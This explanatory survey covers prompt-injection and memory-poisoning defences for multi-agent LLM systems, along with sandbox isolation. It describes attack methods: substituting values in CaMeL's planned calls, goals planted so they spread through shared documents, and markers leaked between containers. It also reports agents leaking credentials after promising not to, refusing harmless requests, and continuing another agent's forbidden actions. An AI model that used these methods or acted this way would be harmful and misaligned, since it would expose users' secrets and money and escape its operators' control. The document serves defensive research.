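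Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five specialised agents that looked for links between drugs and health outcomes. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before reading US drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs when only a prompt enforced this rule, and none when FORGE enforced it. All 15 answers were still correct with FORGE, but the average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The result shows that a monitor can stop agents from skipping a required step, but the experiment included no attacks and so did not show that a monitor can withstand an adversary.

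### Planning without untrusted text

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "privileged" model that has tools but never reads untrusted data, and a "quarantined" model that reads the data but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as VAR, and the privileged model can call an email tool to send the contents of VAR without seeing them.

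CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses a privileged model to decide the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a call.

Hidden text can still change the values in a planned call. Ji and colleagues asked CaMeL to give the owner's daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had substituted another ID by adding text to the message. CaMeL followed its plan correctly and gave the attacker access. A rule that accepted only trusted values would have prevented this, but it would also have rejected the daughter's real ID, which came from the same message.

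Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to analyse CaMeL-style agents. An attacker who can see a refused request and its values may learn private data that the quarantined model has read. In the case analysed, showing only the name of the refused tool is safe. An operator should therefore be careful about who can read the monitor's error messages.

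A fixed plan also doesn't suit every job. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that programming agents have to inspect files and run commands repeatedly. It proposes using one agent to explore untrusted material and another to act, with controlled communication between them.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. It hides untrusted text from the planning model but lets the model read it when necessary. From then on, the monitor treats the model's proposals as influenced by untrusted text and blocks those that the policy forbids. The planning model can also ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction.

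On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With FIDES and its policy checks, Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks after reviewing the results by hand. The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed without attacks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
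| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, the ordinary agent without checks completed 84% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES with checks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but once the agent has read the file, the policy blocks most payments. The shop's purchasing agent would have the same problem with a supplier's invoice.

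Some of the loss occurred because the model had difficulty using hidden values. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with the weaker model. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better, but they would still be unable to complete tasks that the policy forbids.

### The cost of strict rules

The main objection to these monitors is that they block too much useful work. If a monitor makes agents fail at half their tasks, their owner may switch it off or add broad exceptions.

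Palumbo and colleagues measured this trade-off by applying the FIDES policy and their own "provenance" policy to AgentDojo. The provenance policy checks each action and its values. It can permit a payment even after the agent has read untrusted text, if the user asked for the payment and the recipient came from an acceptable source. All four set-ups in the table ran on GPT-4o and repeated the user's request in the prompt after each batch of tool results.

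| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools at the start | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

These results support the earlier finding that the FIDES policy stops nearly all of these attacks but also prevents much useful work. They are not a direct replication, because Palumbo and colleagues enforced the policy through their own monitor. The provenance policy let through slightly more attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many harmless tasks under it, which means that much of the work lost under the FIDES policy is due to how broad its rule is. The provenance policy still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

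Enforcement can also help an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE refused an action, it explained why, so the agent could correct the mistake. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The test favoured the monitor because the airline's rules were already written down and agents were rewarded for following them.

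The amount of legitimate work that restrictions block therefore depends heavily on how precisely an operator can describe the job. Limiting orders to €1,000 and six known suppliers would block little of the purchasing agent's normal work. A rule against sending anything after reading a stranger's text would stop the mailbox agent from answering customers.

### Who wrote the attacks and the rules

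The low attack rates come from favourable conditions. Jing wrote the benchmark, the rules and the system under test. Ji and colleagues wrote their policies for the same attack routes they then tested. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A shop owner has no such list of future attacks, and if she wrongly labels a field as trusted, an instruction hidden there may get through.

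The attacks in these benchmarks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and try again after a refusal. For example, CaMeL protects the plan, so Ji and colleagues attacked its door-access task by changing the ID instead. An outside team with time to study SEAgent or FORGE might find similar gaps.

Some of the protection should still hold, because rewording an email won't get an attacker past a rule that blocks every payment based on that email. The attacker would instead need to find a wrong label, an action the rules permit or a route around the monitor. But most of the tests involved a single agent, and more such routes exist when several agents share files and services.

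### Agents that can reach credentials

A monitor at the tool boundary may not check the text of an agent's replies. In the AgentDojo tests by Palumbo and colleagues, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check. An agent that can read a password could reveal it in the same way.

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests in which agents revealed credentials. They tested OpenClaw, the open-source agent, with several language models. They report individual cases without success rates, so the tests show that such leaks can happen but not how often. Both work for Okta, which sells identity management for AI agents and advertises it on the same page.

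In one test, an agent asked to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website entered its stored passwords and access keys in the email field. It ran on a small model without the usual safety training. Agents on more cautious models also disclosed secrets. One supplied an access token and then warned that it should be revoked. In another test, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the user's chat account. The agent agreed not to show a token in the chat, but after a restart cleared its context, it sent a screenshot that contained the token. Caution also led agents to refuse harmless requests. One would not explain how a token was stored, although that information was public.

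Kirk and Daly conclude that operators should limit what agents can access, because an agent cannot reveal a secret it never received. This advice suits Okta's business, but the argument does not depend on its products. The screenshot case shows that leaving a secret out of the prompt is not enough. That agent had full access to the computer, including the system's password store, so it could fetch the token when asked. A credential broker would have prevented the agent from accessing the token.

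## Experiments on agents that share memory or run the same model

A credential broker keeps a password away from an agent, but it cannot detect whether the agent is acting on false information that another agent wrote down. Shared memory creates this problem even when every agent has its own account and sandbox. Running the agents on the same model may make it worse, because they then tend to have the same weaknesses.

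### A false supplier account

Suppose the shop's mailbox agent receives an email that appears to come from supplier B and gives a new bank account number. The agent cannot pay anyone, but it can write to the stock list, so it adds the number there. Three weeks later, when the blue kettles run low, the purchasing agent searches the list for supplier B, orders 40 kettles and asks the payment provider to send €720 to the new account.

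The payment passes the same checks as the earlier, genuine kettle order. The owner's plan limits which websites the agent can contact, but not which bank accounts the payment provider will pay. If supplier B takes four weeks to complain about unpaid invoices, the attacker could have collected up to €12,000 by then.

The delay also makes the failure hard to trace. The log correctly shows that the purchasing agent made the payment, but that agent never read the email. Resetting the mailbox agent would leave the false line in the list. The same failure could happen without an attacker if the mailbox agent mixed up two genuine suppliers' account numbers.

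### One contaminated agent in a chain of four

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how far planted content spreads when agents pass work along. A planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator worked in sequence. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but had different instructions and separate contexts. Wang planted content only in the planner, so it could reach the others only through messages, tool results or a shared registry of tools. Wang tested each combination of five kinds of planted content and three levels of protection 20 times, for 300 runs in total. Another model judged whether each agent's output reflected the planted content.

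Without protection, the planted content appeared in the planner's output in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. An operator who checked only the planner's output would therefore have missed at least 35 runs in which the final output was contaminated. The planner's output may have looked clean in these runs because a plan can pass on an instruction without showing its effect.

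| Protection at each handoff | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated | Average number of agents contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% | 2.34 |
| Comparison with clean reference outputs | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Adaptive anomaly detection | 4% | 60% | 0% | 0.72 |

Comparing outputs with reference outputs kept every final output clean, but the operator must have produced the references before the contamination. Wang therefore treats the result as an upper bound. The shop might have a suitable reference for supplier B's account, such as last year's contract, but none for a summary of this morning's email. The anomaly detector looks for unusual behaviour and adjusts its own thresholds.

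Neither check kept the content inside the planner. With the reference check, an average of 0.74 means 74 contaminated agents across 60 runs. Since the last agent was never among them, at least seven runs must have had two or three contaminated agents. In the shop, a contaminated agent in the middle of the chain might make a payment before anything checks the final output. Wang's test measured text and included no payments.

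In a separate test, Wang checked how long planted content lasts within a conversation. Three small models each received four types of content, with five runs per combination. A planted preference, such as always recommending one programming language, still affected every run after 20 turns. GPT-4o-mini never adopted false facts that contradict common knowledge, but two models from Alibaba's Qwen family did. In four of the twelve combinations, the content had no effect at first but affected all five runs by turn 20, so a test immediately after the hostile email arrives may find nothing.

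Wang suggests that a model can reject a false fact when it knows the true one, but has nothing to compare a preference with. By the same reasoning, a model would have no grounds for rejecting a new account number for supplier B.

### Influence that remains in a clean summary

Agents often save space by keeping a summary instead of the whole conversation. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether hostile influence survives summarization. They simulated online discussions of political posts and ran each one twice. The first agent to reply was hostile in one version and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. The Detoxify classifier scored each message for toxic language from 0 to 1.

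The next table shows how much the hostile agent raised the average score of the other agents' messages. Each figure comes from 200 pairs of discussions on GPT-4o-mini.

| Shape of the discussion | One hostile message | Several hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | not reported |
| Tree | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Wide, shallow tree | 0.025 | 0.060 |

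Hostility spread in every discussion shape. The average effect was largest in the chain, where each agent replies to the one before, and smaller where discussions branched. This ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for a single hostile message in the tree runs from 0.01 to 0.22 and overlaps the intervals for all the other shapes. The total effect in a branching discussion can also be large even when the average is low, because there are many more messages.

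Wang and colleagues then gave the agents in a chain a running summary and the message they were answering, but not the earlier conversation. Every summary scored below the toxicity threshold of 0.5, so a filter using that threshold would have passed them all. Yet later messages had average toxicity scores of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one.

Some of that gap came from the message the agents were answering. When the researchers removed that message and left only the summary, the gap fell to 0.097, and the effect averaged over all later messages was only 0.012. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.015 even when the agents could also see the previous message. The evidence for hidden influence through summaries is therefore fairly good for one of these small models and weak for Llama.

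The researchers recommend cleaning text before an agent summarises it. Rewriting suspicious summaries afterwards left a gap of 0.086, while rewriting hostile messages before they entered the record reduced the gap to 0.0006. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the earlier cleaning also changed the messages that the next agents read directly. Another variant, reported in the paper's appendix, kept hostile messages out of the summary but still left a gap of 0.103, which suggests that much of the influence came through the conversation itself.

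Such a filter would find the false account number even harder to catch, because the line in the stock list contains no hostile language, before or after summarising, and looks just like a true one.

### Documents passed between separate memories

The owner could give each agent a private memory, but the agents would still exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested whether planted content can spread through those documents. The researchers simulated workplaces and households in which each person had an assistant with its own memory and files. The assistants could not message one another. They read and wrote documents only when their users asked, and the users passed the documents on.

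Each run began with planted text in one document. To spread, the text had to enter the memory of the assistant that read it, reappear in a document that the assistant later wrote, and then enter another assistant's memory. The main version also relied on an outside service run by the attacker. Affected assistants sent it new documents, and it returned them with a fresh copy of the planted text.

The test used 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants each, and the researchers ran every setting twice per model. All the assistants in a run used the same model and the OpenClaw software.

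| Model | Assistants that stored the planted goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

An assistant that read a contaminated document usually adopted the goal, in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and in all cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The goal's spread depended more on how often assistants came across such documents than on how often they adopted the goal after reading one. Of the documents read by assistants not yet affected, 18% to 55% were contaminated, depending on the model.

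A few widely read documents and assistants caused most of the spread. In larger tests with 30 assistants and three planted documents, 53% of the affected assistants passed the goal to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, 22 of 30 infections traced back to a single document, which was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory does not stop the spread, because the assistant can pick up the goal again from the next contaminated document it reads. In the shop, the stock list could spread a goal in the same way, since the purchasing agent reads it before every order.

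These rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve, because the researchers developed the planted text separately for each model and tried to keep going until it spread reliably. This took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the text was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs.

The shop's sandboxes would block the main version of the attack, because the outside service is not on their lists of permitted addresses. The assistants would then have to reproduce the planted text from memory, and the text degrades with each handoff. The researchers also tested a classifier that checks entries before an assistant stores them. It caught every contaminated memory from their main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. OpenClaw does not screen memories this way by default.

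### PerMIT and the confirmation of exact values

Some stored information is useful even though it came from an untrusted source. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a design that lets an agent use such information without reading it first. Like the earlier designs with a privileged and a quarantined model, PerMIT pairs a protected model, which plans and uses tools, with a reader that searches untrusted memory but has no tools.

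PerMIT treats text that the user typed as trusted, and emails, web pages and other tool results as untrusted until someone confirms them. When the reader finds a value, the protected model receives only a handle, a label that stands for the value without revealing it. The protected model has seven memory operations.

| Operation | Effect | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `write` | stores a note that the protected model wrote | an acknowledgement |
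| `recall` | fetches a stored item | the text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| `fill` | has the reader look for a value in untrusted memory | a handle |
| `crystallize` | has the reader write a summary in a fixed format | a handle |
| `display` | shows content to the user | an acknowledgement |
| `confirm` | requests approval of an exact value for a named tool | the decision, and access to the text if approved |
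| `evict` | deletes an item | an acknowledgement |

If the shop's stock list worked this way, the purchasing agent would use `fill` to look for supplier B's account and pass the resulting handle to the payment tool. Before any money moved, the software would show the owner the exact number, its source and the task. She could compare the number with an old invoice and reject it. If she accepted it, PerMIT would save a trusted copy and make the payment.

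Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. The first, action integrity, is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, concerns what hidden text can influence. Take two runs, r₁ and r₂, with the same starting point, typed input, schedule and random choices, but different untrusted text. Let D(r) be everything the software shows the user in run r, including her decisions, and let B(r) be everything the protected model does. Then

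D(r₁) = D(r₂) implies B(r₁) = B(r₂).

Hidden text can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if it changes what the user sees on her screen or what she decides. The researchers used Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proofs for the single-user case.

The proofs assume that the software labels every item correctly by its source, never alters stored items and displays exactly the value it will use. Action integrity also assumes that approval authorises the value for the tool. An approved value can still be wrong, so PerMIT will allow the payment if the owner approves the false account number.

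An approval covers a value and a tool, but not a purpose, an amount or a date. Once the owner has approved supplier B's account for the payment tool, the agent can send a payment meant for supplier C to that account without asking again. A wrong approval would also remain valid for later orders.

A failure in another defence shows why the labelling assumption matters. The defence was meant to block outgoing email after the agent read untrusted text, but one search tool did not report what it had read to the blocking component. In all four successful attacks on one model, that component still treated the session as trusted.

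### How simpler measures compare

Jiang and colleagues compared PerMIT with simpler defences on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email assistant stores a hostile message and may later send private data to the attacker. According to their summary of the benchmark, the attack success rate on unprotected assistants did not fall even after 100 unrelated sessions. The next table shows results for Kimi-K2.5 with a searchable memory, one of the most vulnerable combinations.

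| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Average score on seven kinds of harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% |
| Remember only what the user wrote | 0% | 63% |
| Store nothing after reading outside content | 0% | 32% |
| Store only short entries | 10% | 56% |
| Block outgoing tools after reading outside content | 0% | 48% |
| Compare the reasoning that different memories lead to | 70% | 66% |
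| Have a model check each retrieved item | 0% | 68% |
| PerMIT, every request approved | 10% | 91% |
| PerMIT, same model decides on requests | 0% | 91% |

Two simple measures stopped every attack in this test with little or no drawback. One recorded where text came from and saved only the user's own words to memory. The other had a model check each item before the agent used it. A few attacks still succeeded with other models and memory systems. The first measure would not suit a mailbox agent, which has to remember what customers write.

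PerMIT's main advantage here was that the agent completed more harmless tasks. Approving every request still reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 10%, so most of the reduction did not depend on anyone rejecting requests. PerMIT also replaced the memory search with a more capable reader, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confirmation. Each combination was apparently tested with only 20 attacks, and zero successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. No one searched for attacks that work against PerMIT's checking models. PerMIT may also prevent fewer attacks on newer models, since no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

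In a set of 120 harmless checks on three models, PerMIT made roughly one confirmation request per check. When the same model decided on these requests, it wrongly rejected 9% to 13% of them. So many requests could cause approval fatigue in an owner who answers them herself.

The owner can prevent the false payment more simply by keeping supplier account numbers in a separate list that agents can read but not change, and having the payment provider refuse any other account. None of these studies tested read-only sharing by itself, but this protection does not depend on how a model behaves. The mailbox agent could still write a false account number in the stock list, but the payment provider would refuse to pay it.

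If the mailbox agent kept a separate store of notes for each customer, and loaded only the notes for the customer it was answering, it would have no other customer's address to reveal. A record of who wrote each line, and from which email, would let the owner remove everything that came from a hostile message. That record would prevent the first loss only if software acted on it before a payment and it stayed attached to the line when an agent summarised or rewrote it.

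Sharing less can also make agents perform worse. Jiang and colleagues had groups of up to 90 agents build a common store of advice for telephone support tasks. A new agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 80% with the store built by 90 agents and 65% without it. Kimi-K2.5 improved from 79% to 89%, but GLM-5 was already at 96% and gained almost nothing. In a similar banking test, where agents could already look up the information they needed, sharing did not help. An operator therefore loses little by separating memories when agents can get the same facts from a reliable record.

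### Does a second model help?

Using the same model for every reviewer can also weaken the review of entries in PerMIT's shared store. An entry normally becomes available to everyone without further confirmation after ten reviewers have approved it. Suppose two of the ten are hostile and each honest reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a bad entry. If the eight honest reviewers make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. If they are copies that always miss the same entries, the chance is 40%. This calculation leaves out the separate procedure for disputed entries.

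In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, reviewers whose mistakes were correlated accepted more bad entries and removed more good ones. The researchers therefore recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. Their live test used one model family at a time for all reviewing. None of the 12 planted entries became available to everyone, but 12 is too few to estimate a low failure rate.

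Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two wrong answers chosen at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

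Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it cannot be used as the share of common failures in the common-cause formula.

Wang's data on planted content allow a rough check of how often two different models fail on the same case. Without protection, the content contaminated DeepSeek-V3 in 15 of 20 cases and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite in 14 of 20. If both models faced the same 20 cases, at least nine must have contaminated both. Running two agents on different models instead of the same one might therefore have prevented some joint failures, but many would have remained.

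Wang also compared two ways of checking an answer, one using the same model in a fresh context without the planted content and the other using an external check. The table shows four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Contaminated without a check | Same model checks in a fresh context | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 70% | 15% | 0% |
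| MiniMax-Text-01 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 50% | 10% |

The external check did better for all eight models. Wang describes it both as validation by another model and as a comparison with reference outputs, so the improvement may come from the references. A fresh context helped even without a second model. When models checked their answers in the same contaminated context, the results varied by model. Contamination fell from 100% to 55% with Gemini-2.0-Flash but did not change with GPT-4o-mini. With Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 70% to 80%, which is two more cases out of 20 and could be chance.

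Copies of a model often accept what another copy has written. In Wang's chain of four agents, the validator had the highest contamination rate. In the document study, assistants usually adopted goals planted in files that other copies had written. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The chain and document tests had no comparison group in which a different model read the same text, so they do not show whether a model accepts text from its own copies more readily than text from other agents.

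Using a different model as a reviewer probably reduces joint failures somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much for agents that make payments. The reviewer's access to information also matters. A reviewer that runs the same model as the purchasing agent but can see the original contract could notice that the account number has changed, whereas a different model that sees only the stock list could not.

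Several of these tests used GPT-4o-mini or other models that are now old and small, and the document study shows large differences even among newer models. The studies also did not vary memory, credentials and model independently. A suitable experiment would give agents the same tasks under all eight combinations of shared or separate memory, shared or separate credentials, and the same or different models, and count harmful actions. Without that, the owner cannot compare how much harm each kind of separation would prevent.

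## Tests and code audits of sandboxes meant to separate agents

The agents in those experiments exchanged text through memory and documents they were meant to share. Agents can also affect one another through resources that nobody thought of as shared, such as a network that the sandbox software creates by default. Whether a sandbox prevents this depends on the type of sandbox and what the operator connects to it.

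### What each kind of sandbox separates

A process sandbox runs the agent's code as an ordinary program, and the kernel blocks any request that breaks a set of rules. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and devices for every program. A container also gives the code its own view of the files, running programs and network, but still uses the host's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel on simulated hardware.

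| | Process sandbox | Container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | the host's | the host's | its own |
| Network | the host's, limited by rules | its own address, often on a network with other containers | a virtual connection, which may lead to a common network |
| Storage | the host's files, limited by rules | its own file system, plus any folders the operator adds | its own virtual disk, plus any folders the operator adds |
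| Outside accounts | not separated | not separated | not separated |

The last row is the same for all three because outside accounts are on someone else's computer. If the shop's mailbox and purchasing agents share a login to a supplier's website, either can read what the other saved there, even if each runs in its own microVM.

All containers on a host share one kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. An attacker who takes over the mailbox agent's container could use such a bug to reach the bookkeeping agent's bank key. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends stronger isolation than a standard container for agents that run code they generate. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) also considers containers weaker than microVMs, but leaves open how either compares with rules the kernel enforces on processes,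 such as Apple's Seatbelt. The sandboxes built into the coding agents Claude Code and Codex use such rules.

Process sandboxes are popular partly because they are lightweight. The one described in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds about five milliseconds to a program's startup time. Containers and microVMs take longer to start, and somebody has to maintain their disk images.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products on one server with their default settings. Code inside Daytona, the container product, ran on the host's kernel, while the three microVM products each ran their own kernel. The fifth product, gVisor, puts an ordinary program that imitates a kernel between the agent's code and the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked which of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks code inside each sandbox could reach.

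| Product | Kind | Features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | imitation kernel | 5 |
| E2B | microVM | 7 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 11 |
| Daytona | container | 11 |
| Arrakis | microVM | 12 |

One microVM product did slightly worse on this count than the container. The count is a rough guide, because a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable and an attack's result also depends on the kernel version inside the sandbox. Sandboxes also differ in how recently their software was updated. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of E2B still defaulted to an engine that its makers had last updated 399 days earlier.

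Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not test whether code in one sandbox can reach another sandbox directly. Their results still matter to an operator with several agents, because an attacker who controls the host can usually reach every sandbox on it.

Agents in separate sandboxes often share storage, which lets them affect each other without any attack. According to *Aegis OS* (2026), the sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code block the folders that hold login keys but leave the live working folder open for reading and writing. Two agents working on the same project can therefore read and change each other's files. In a test where ten organisations' confidential files were kept in one store, an unconfined program read all ten. When Aegis OS checked the caller's organisation on each request, it refused all ten. The test came from the system's own designers, but the result follows from the rule, since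 nothing else in the store would have blocked the requests.

*Airlock* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which a second virtual machine handles all of an agent's network and storage access. Even this would not separate two agents that are both allowed to write to the same online account.

### Markers sent between containers

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the technology company Tencent looked for unintended routes in software that tests agents. Such software often runs many copies of an agent at once, each on its own task, and the results mean little if one copy can read another's answers. The researchers examined 14 set-ups from 15 public code repositories and ran five local tests on selected ones.

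One set-up was mini-SWE-agent, a small programming agent that can run each task in a container. It does not assign each task a separate network, so Docker, the software that manages the containers, put them all on its default network. The researchers started two containers, A and B, with no common folder. B first tried to read a newly generated marker before A had offered it and failed, which showed that B did not already have a copy. A then offered a file containing the marker, and B received the marker exactly. The researchers tried three markers, and all three got across.

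They then switched off B's network. B could still run commands locally but could no longer read the marker, so it had been reaching the marker over the network.

The result was different with Harbor, another system for running agents in Docker, whose standard template creates a separate network for each project. The sender could read its own marker, which showed that its service was working, but the other container's direct request timed out. The difference came from how the two systems arrange their container networks.

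Other routes lay in storage and accounts. The table separates what the researchers tested from what they only read in the source code.

| System | What the agents or runs might share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Docker's default network | test: three markers passed |
| Harbor | nothing found by a direct request | test: the request timed out |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring step | a working folder for repeated attempts at one task | test: one attempt could overwrite another's files |
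| τ-bench, retail tasks | nothing found in the loaded data | test: two runs received independent copies |
| Inspect, generated Docker settings | no network | source code only |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | web applications and user accounts | source code only |

WebArena is a set of practice websites for agents that use a browser, and BrowserGym is software that connects agents to it. Each agent gets its own browser context, which keeps its cookies and open pages separate from other agents', much like a private window. But the contexts log in to the same websites with the same account settings, and each website has one database, so a comment that one agent saves may appear in another agent's browser. This can happen even if the agents run at different times, because the comment stays in the database.

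Wu and colleagues call this a candidate route, because they did not send a marker through it. The software also limits which tasks run together, which makes interference less likely. The shop could have the same problem on a supplier's website. If the purchasing agent places orders there and the bookkeeping agent downloads invoices under the same login, text could pass between them through a "delivery notes" field that both can open, however well the owner had separated their browsers.

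### From an open route to a spreading failure

The marker tests measured whether text could travel. Wu and colleagues also used a separate experiment and a mathematical model to study how one agent's bad behaviour might spread through a large group.

The experiment used 20 simulated tasks, such as handling a refund or responding to a security incident. Four models received each task in three forms: as ordinary work, as a direct request for a forbidden action, and as another agent's unfinished work in which the forbidden action was the next step. In the last form, the new instruction was only "Continue". The models took the forbidden action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, 10% to 90% of direct requests and 40% to 95% of the cases with unfinished work. Each model took the forbidden action more often with unfinished work than with direct requests, though the difference was only one case in 20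 for the model that obeyed 90% of the direct requests. A modified model had written the unfinished work in advance, so no agent sent anything to another.

The model borrows from the study of epidemics. In its simplest form, an affected agent passes its unsafe work to d others before it recovers or somebody stops it, and each recipient adopts it with probability q. The number of affected agents tends to grow if

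d × q > 1.

If q were 0.5, each affected agent would have to reach more than two others. Cutting a network route lowers d, and training agents to reconsider work they inherit lowers q. But Wu and colleagues did not measure d, and they warn against inferring the threshold from their experiment, which covers a single handoff. The formula shows why a group of agents that rarely go wrong on their own could fail together. It does not give the probability that the agents in mini-SWE-agent's containers would find each other, and the researchers supplied the address in the marker test.

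### One program with all the user's rights

A sandbox around a program does not separate the parts inside it. Suppose the shop's owner runs all three jobs as separate tasks in one copy of OpenClaw on her laptop. She can give each task its own instructions and list of tools, but the same program reads the email, places the orders and opens the bank records.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited OpenClaw's source code in June 2026. They mention a similar agent, Nanobot, but did not test it. In OpenClaw, the parts of the runtime that build the prompt, load skills, write to memory, contact the network and check permissions all have the same rights on the computer as the user who started it. A flaw in the part that loads skills may therefore give an attacker access to stored passwords, although loading a skill does not require them. The operating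 system would not block this access, because it cannot distinguish the faulty part from the rest of the program.

If the three programs ran under separate operating-system accounts, the kernel would block the mailbox program from opening the bookkeeper's files. When a single program runs all three tasks, its runtime enforces all their limits, so one flaw in the runtime can defeat all of them at once. This is a common-cause failure, and adding rules inside the same program does not remove it.

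To study how often such flaws occur, Zhang and colleagues collected the security advisories that OpenClaw's maintainers published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers could examine source code for 446 of the 602 advisories. The maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 12 of these flaws critical and 134 high. The most common type, with 77 cases, was a missing or faulty authorization check. Another 31 let a file name lead outside the permitted folder.

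Zhang and colleagues then checked whether Semgrep and CodeQL, two automatic tools that search source code for dangerous patterns without running it, could find such flaws. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories from before April, and tested the rules on the 217 later ones.

| Tool | Later flaws found with general rules | With the added rules for agents |
|---|---|---|
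| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The general rules missed most flaws because they match patterns common in ordinary web applications, which rarely load skills or write to an agent's memory. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because a tool got credit for finding a flaw if it flagged anything, even something harmless, in a file that the repair later changed.

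On OpenClaw's current code, the new rules produced more than 3,000 warnings with each tool. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged six of the 50 to be real examples of the pattern. An operator could use the rules to decide where to look, but would have to discard many false alarms.

The audit covers only disclosed flaws. Their number partly reflects how many people examine OpenClaw, so a program with fewer advisories may have had fewer people examining it. The rules also did poorly on flaws that depend on what the programmer intended. For example, a tool cannot detect a missing entry in a list of forbidden addresses without information about which addresses belong there.

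### Tasks and users inside one agent

Operating systems give each running program its own memory. In their May 2026 study, Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent in AI agents and found no deliberate isolation between tasks in OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot or NemoClaw. Each tool's output stays in the shared context and can influence the next call. An agent may separate tasks by accident when it condenses a long history, but none of the four has a policy for separating them.

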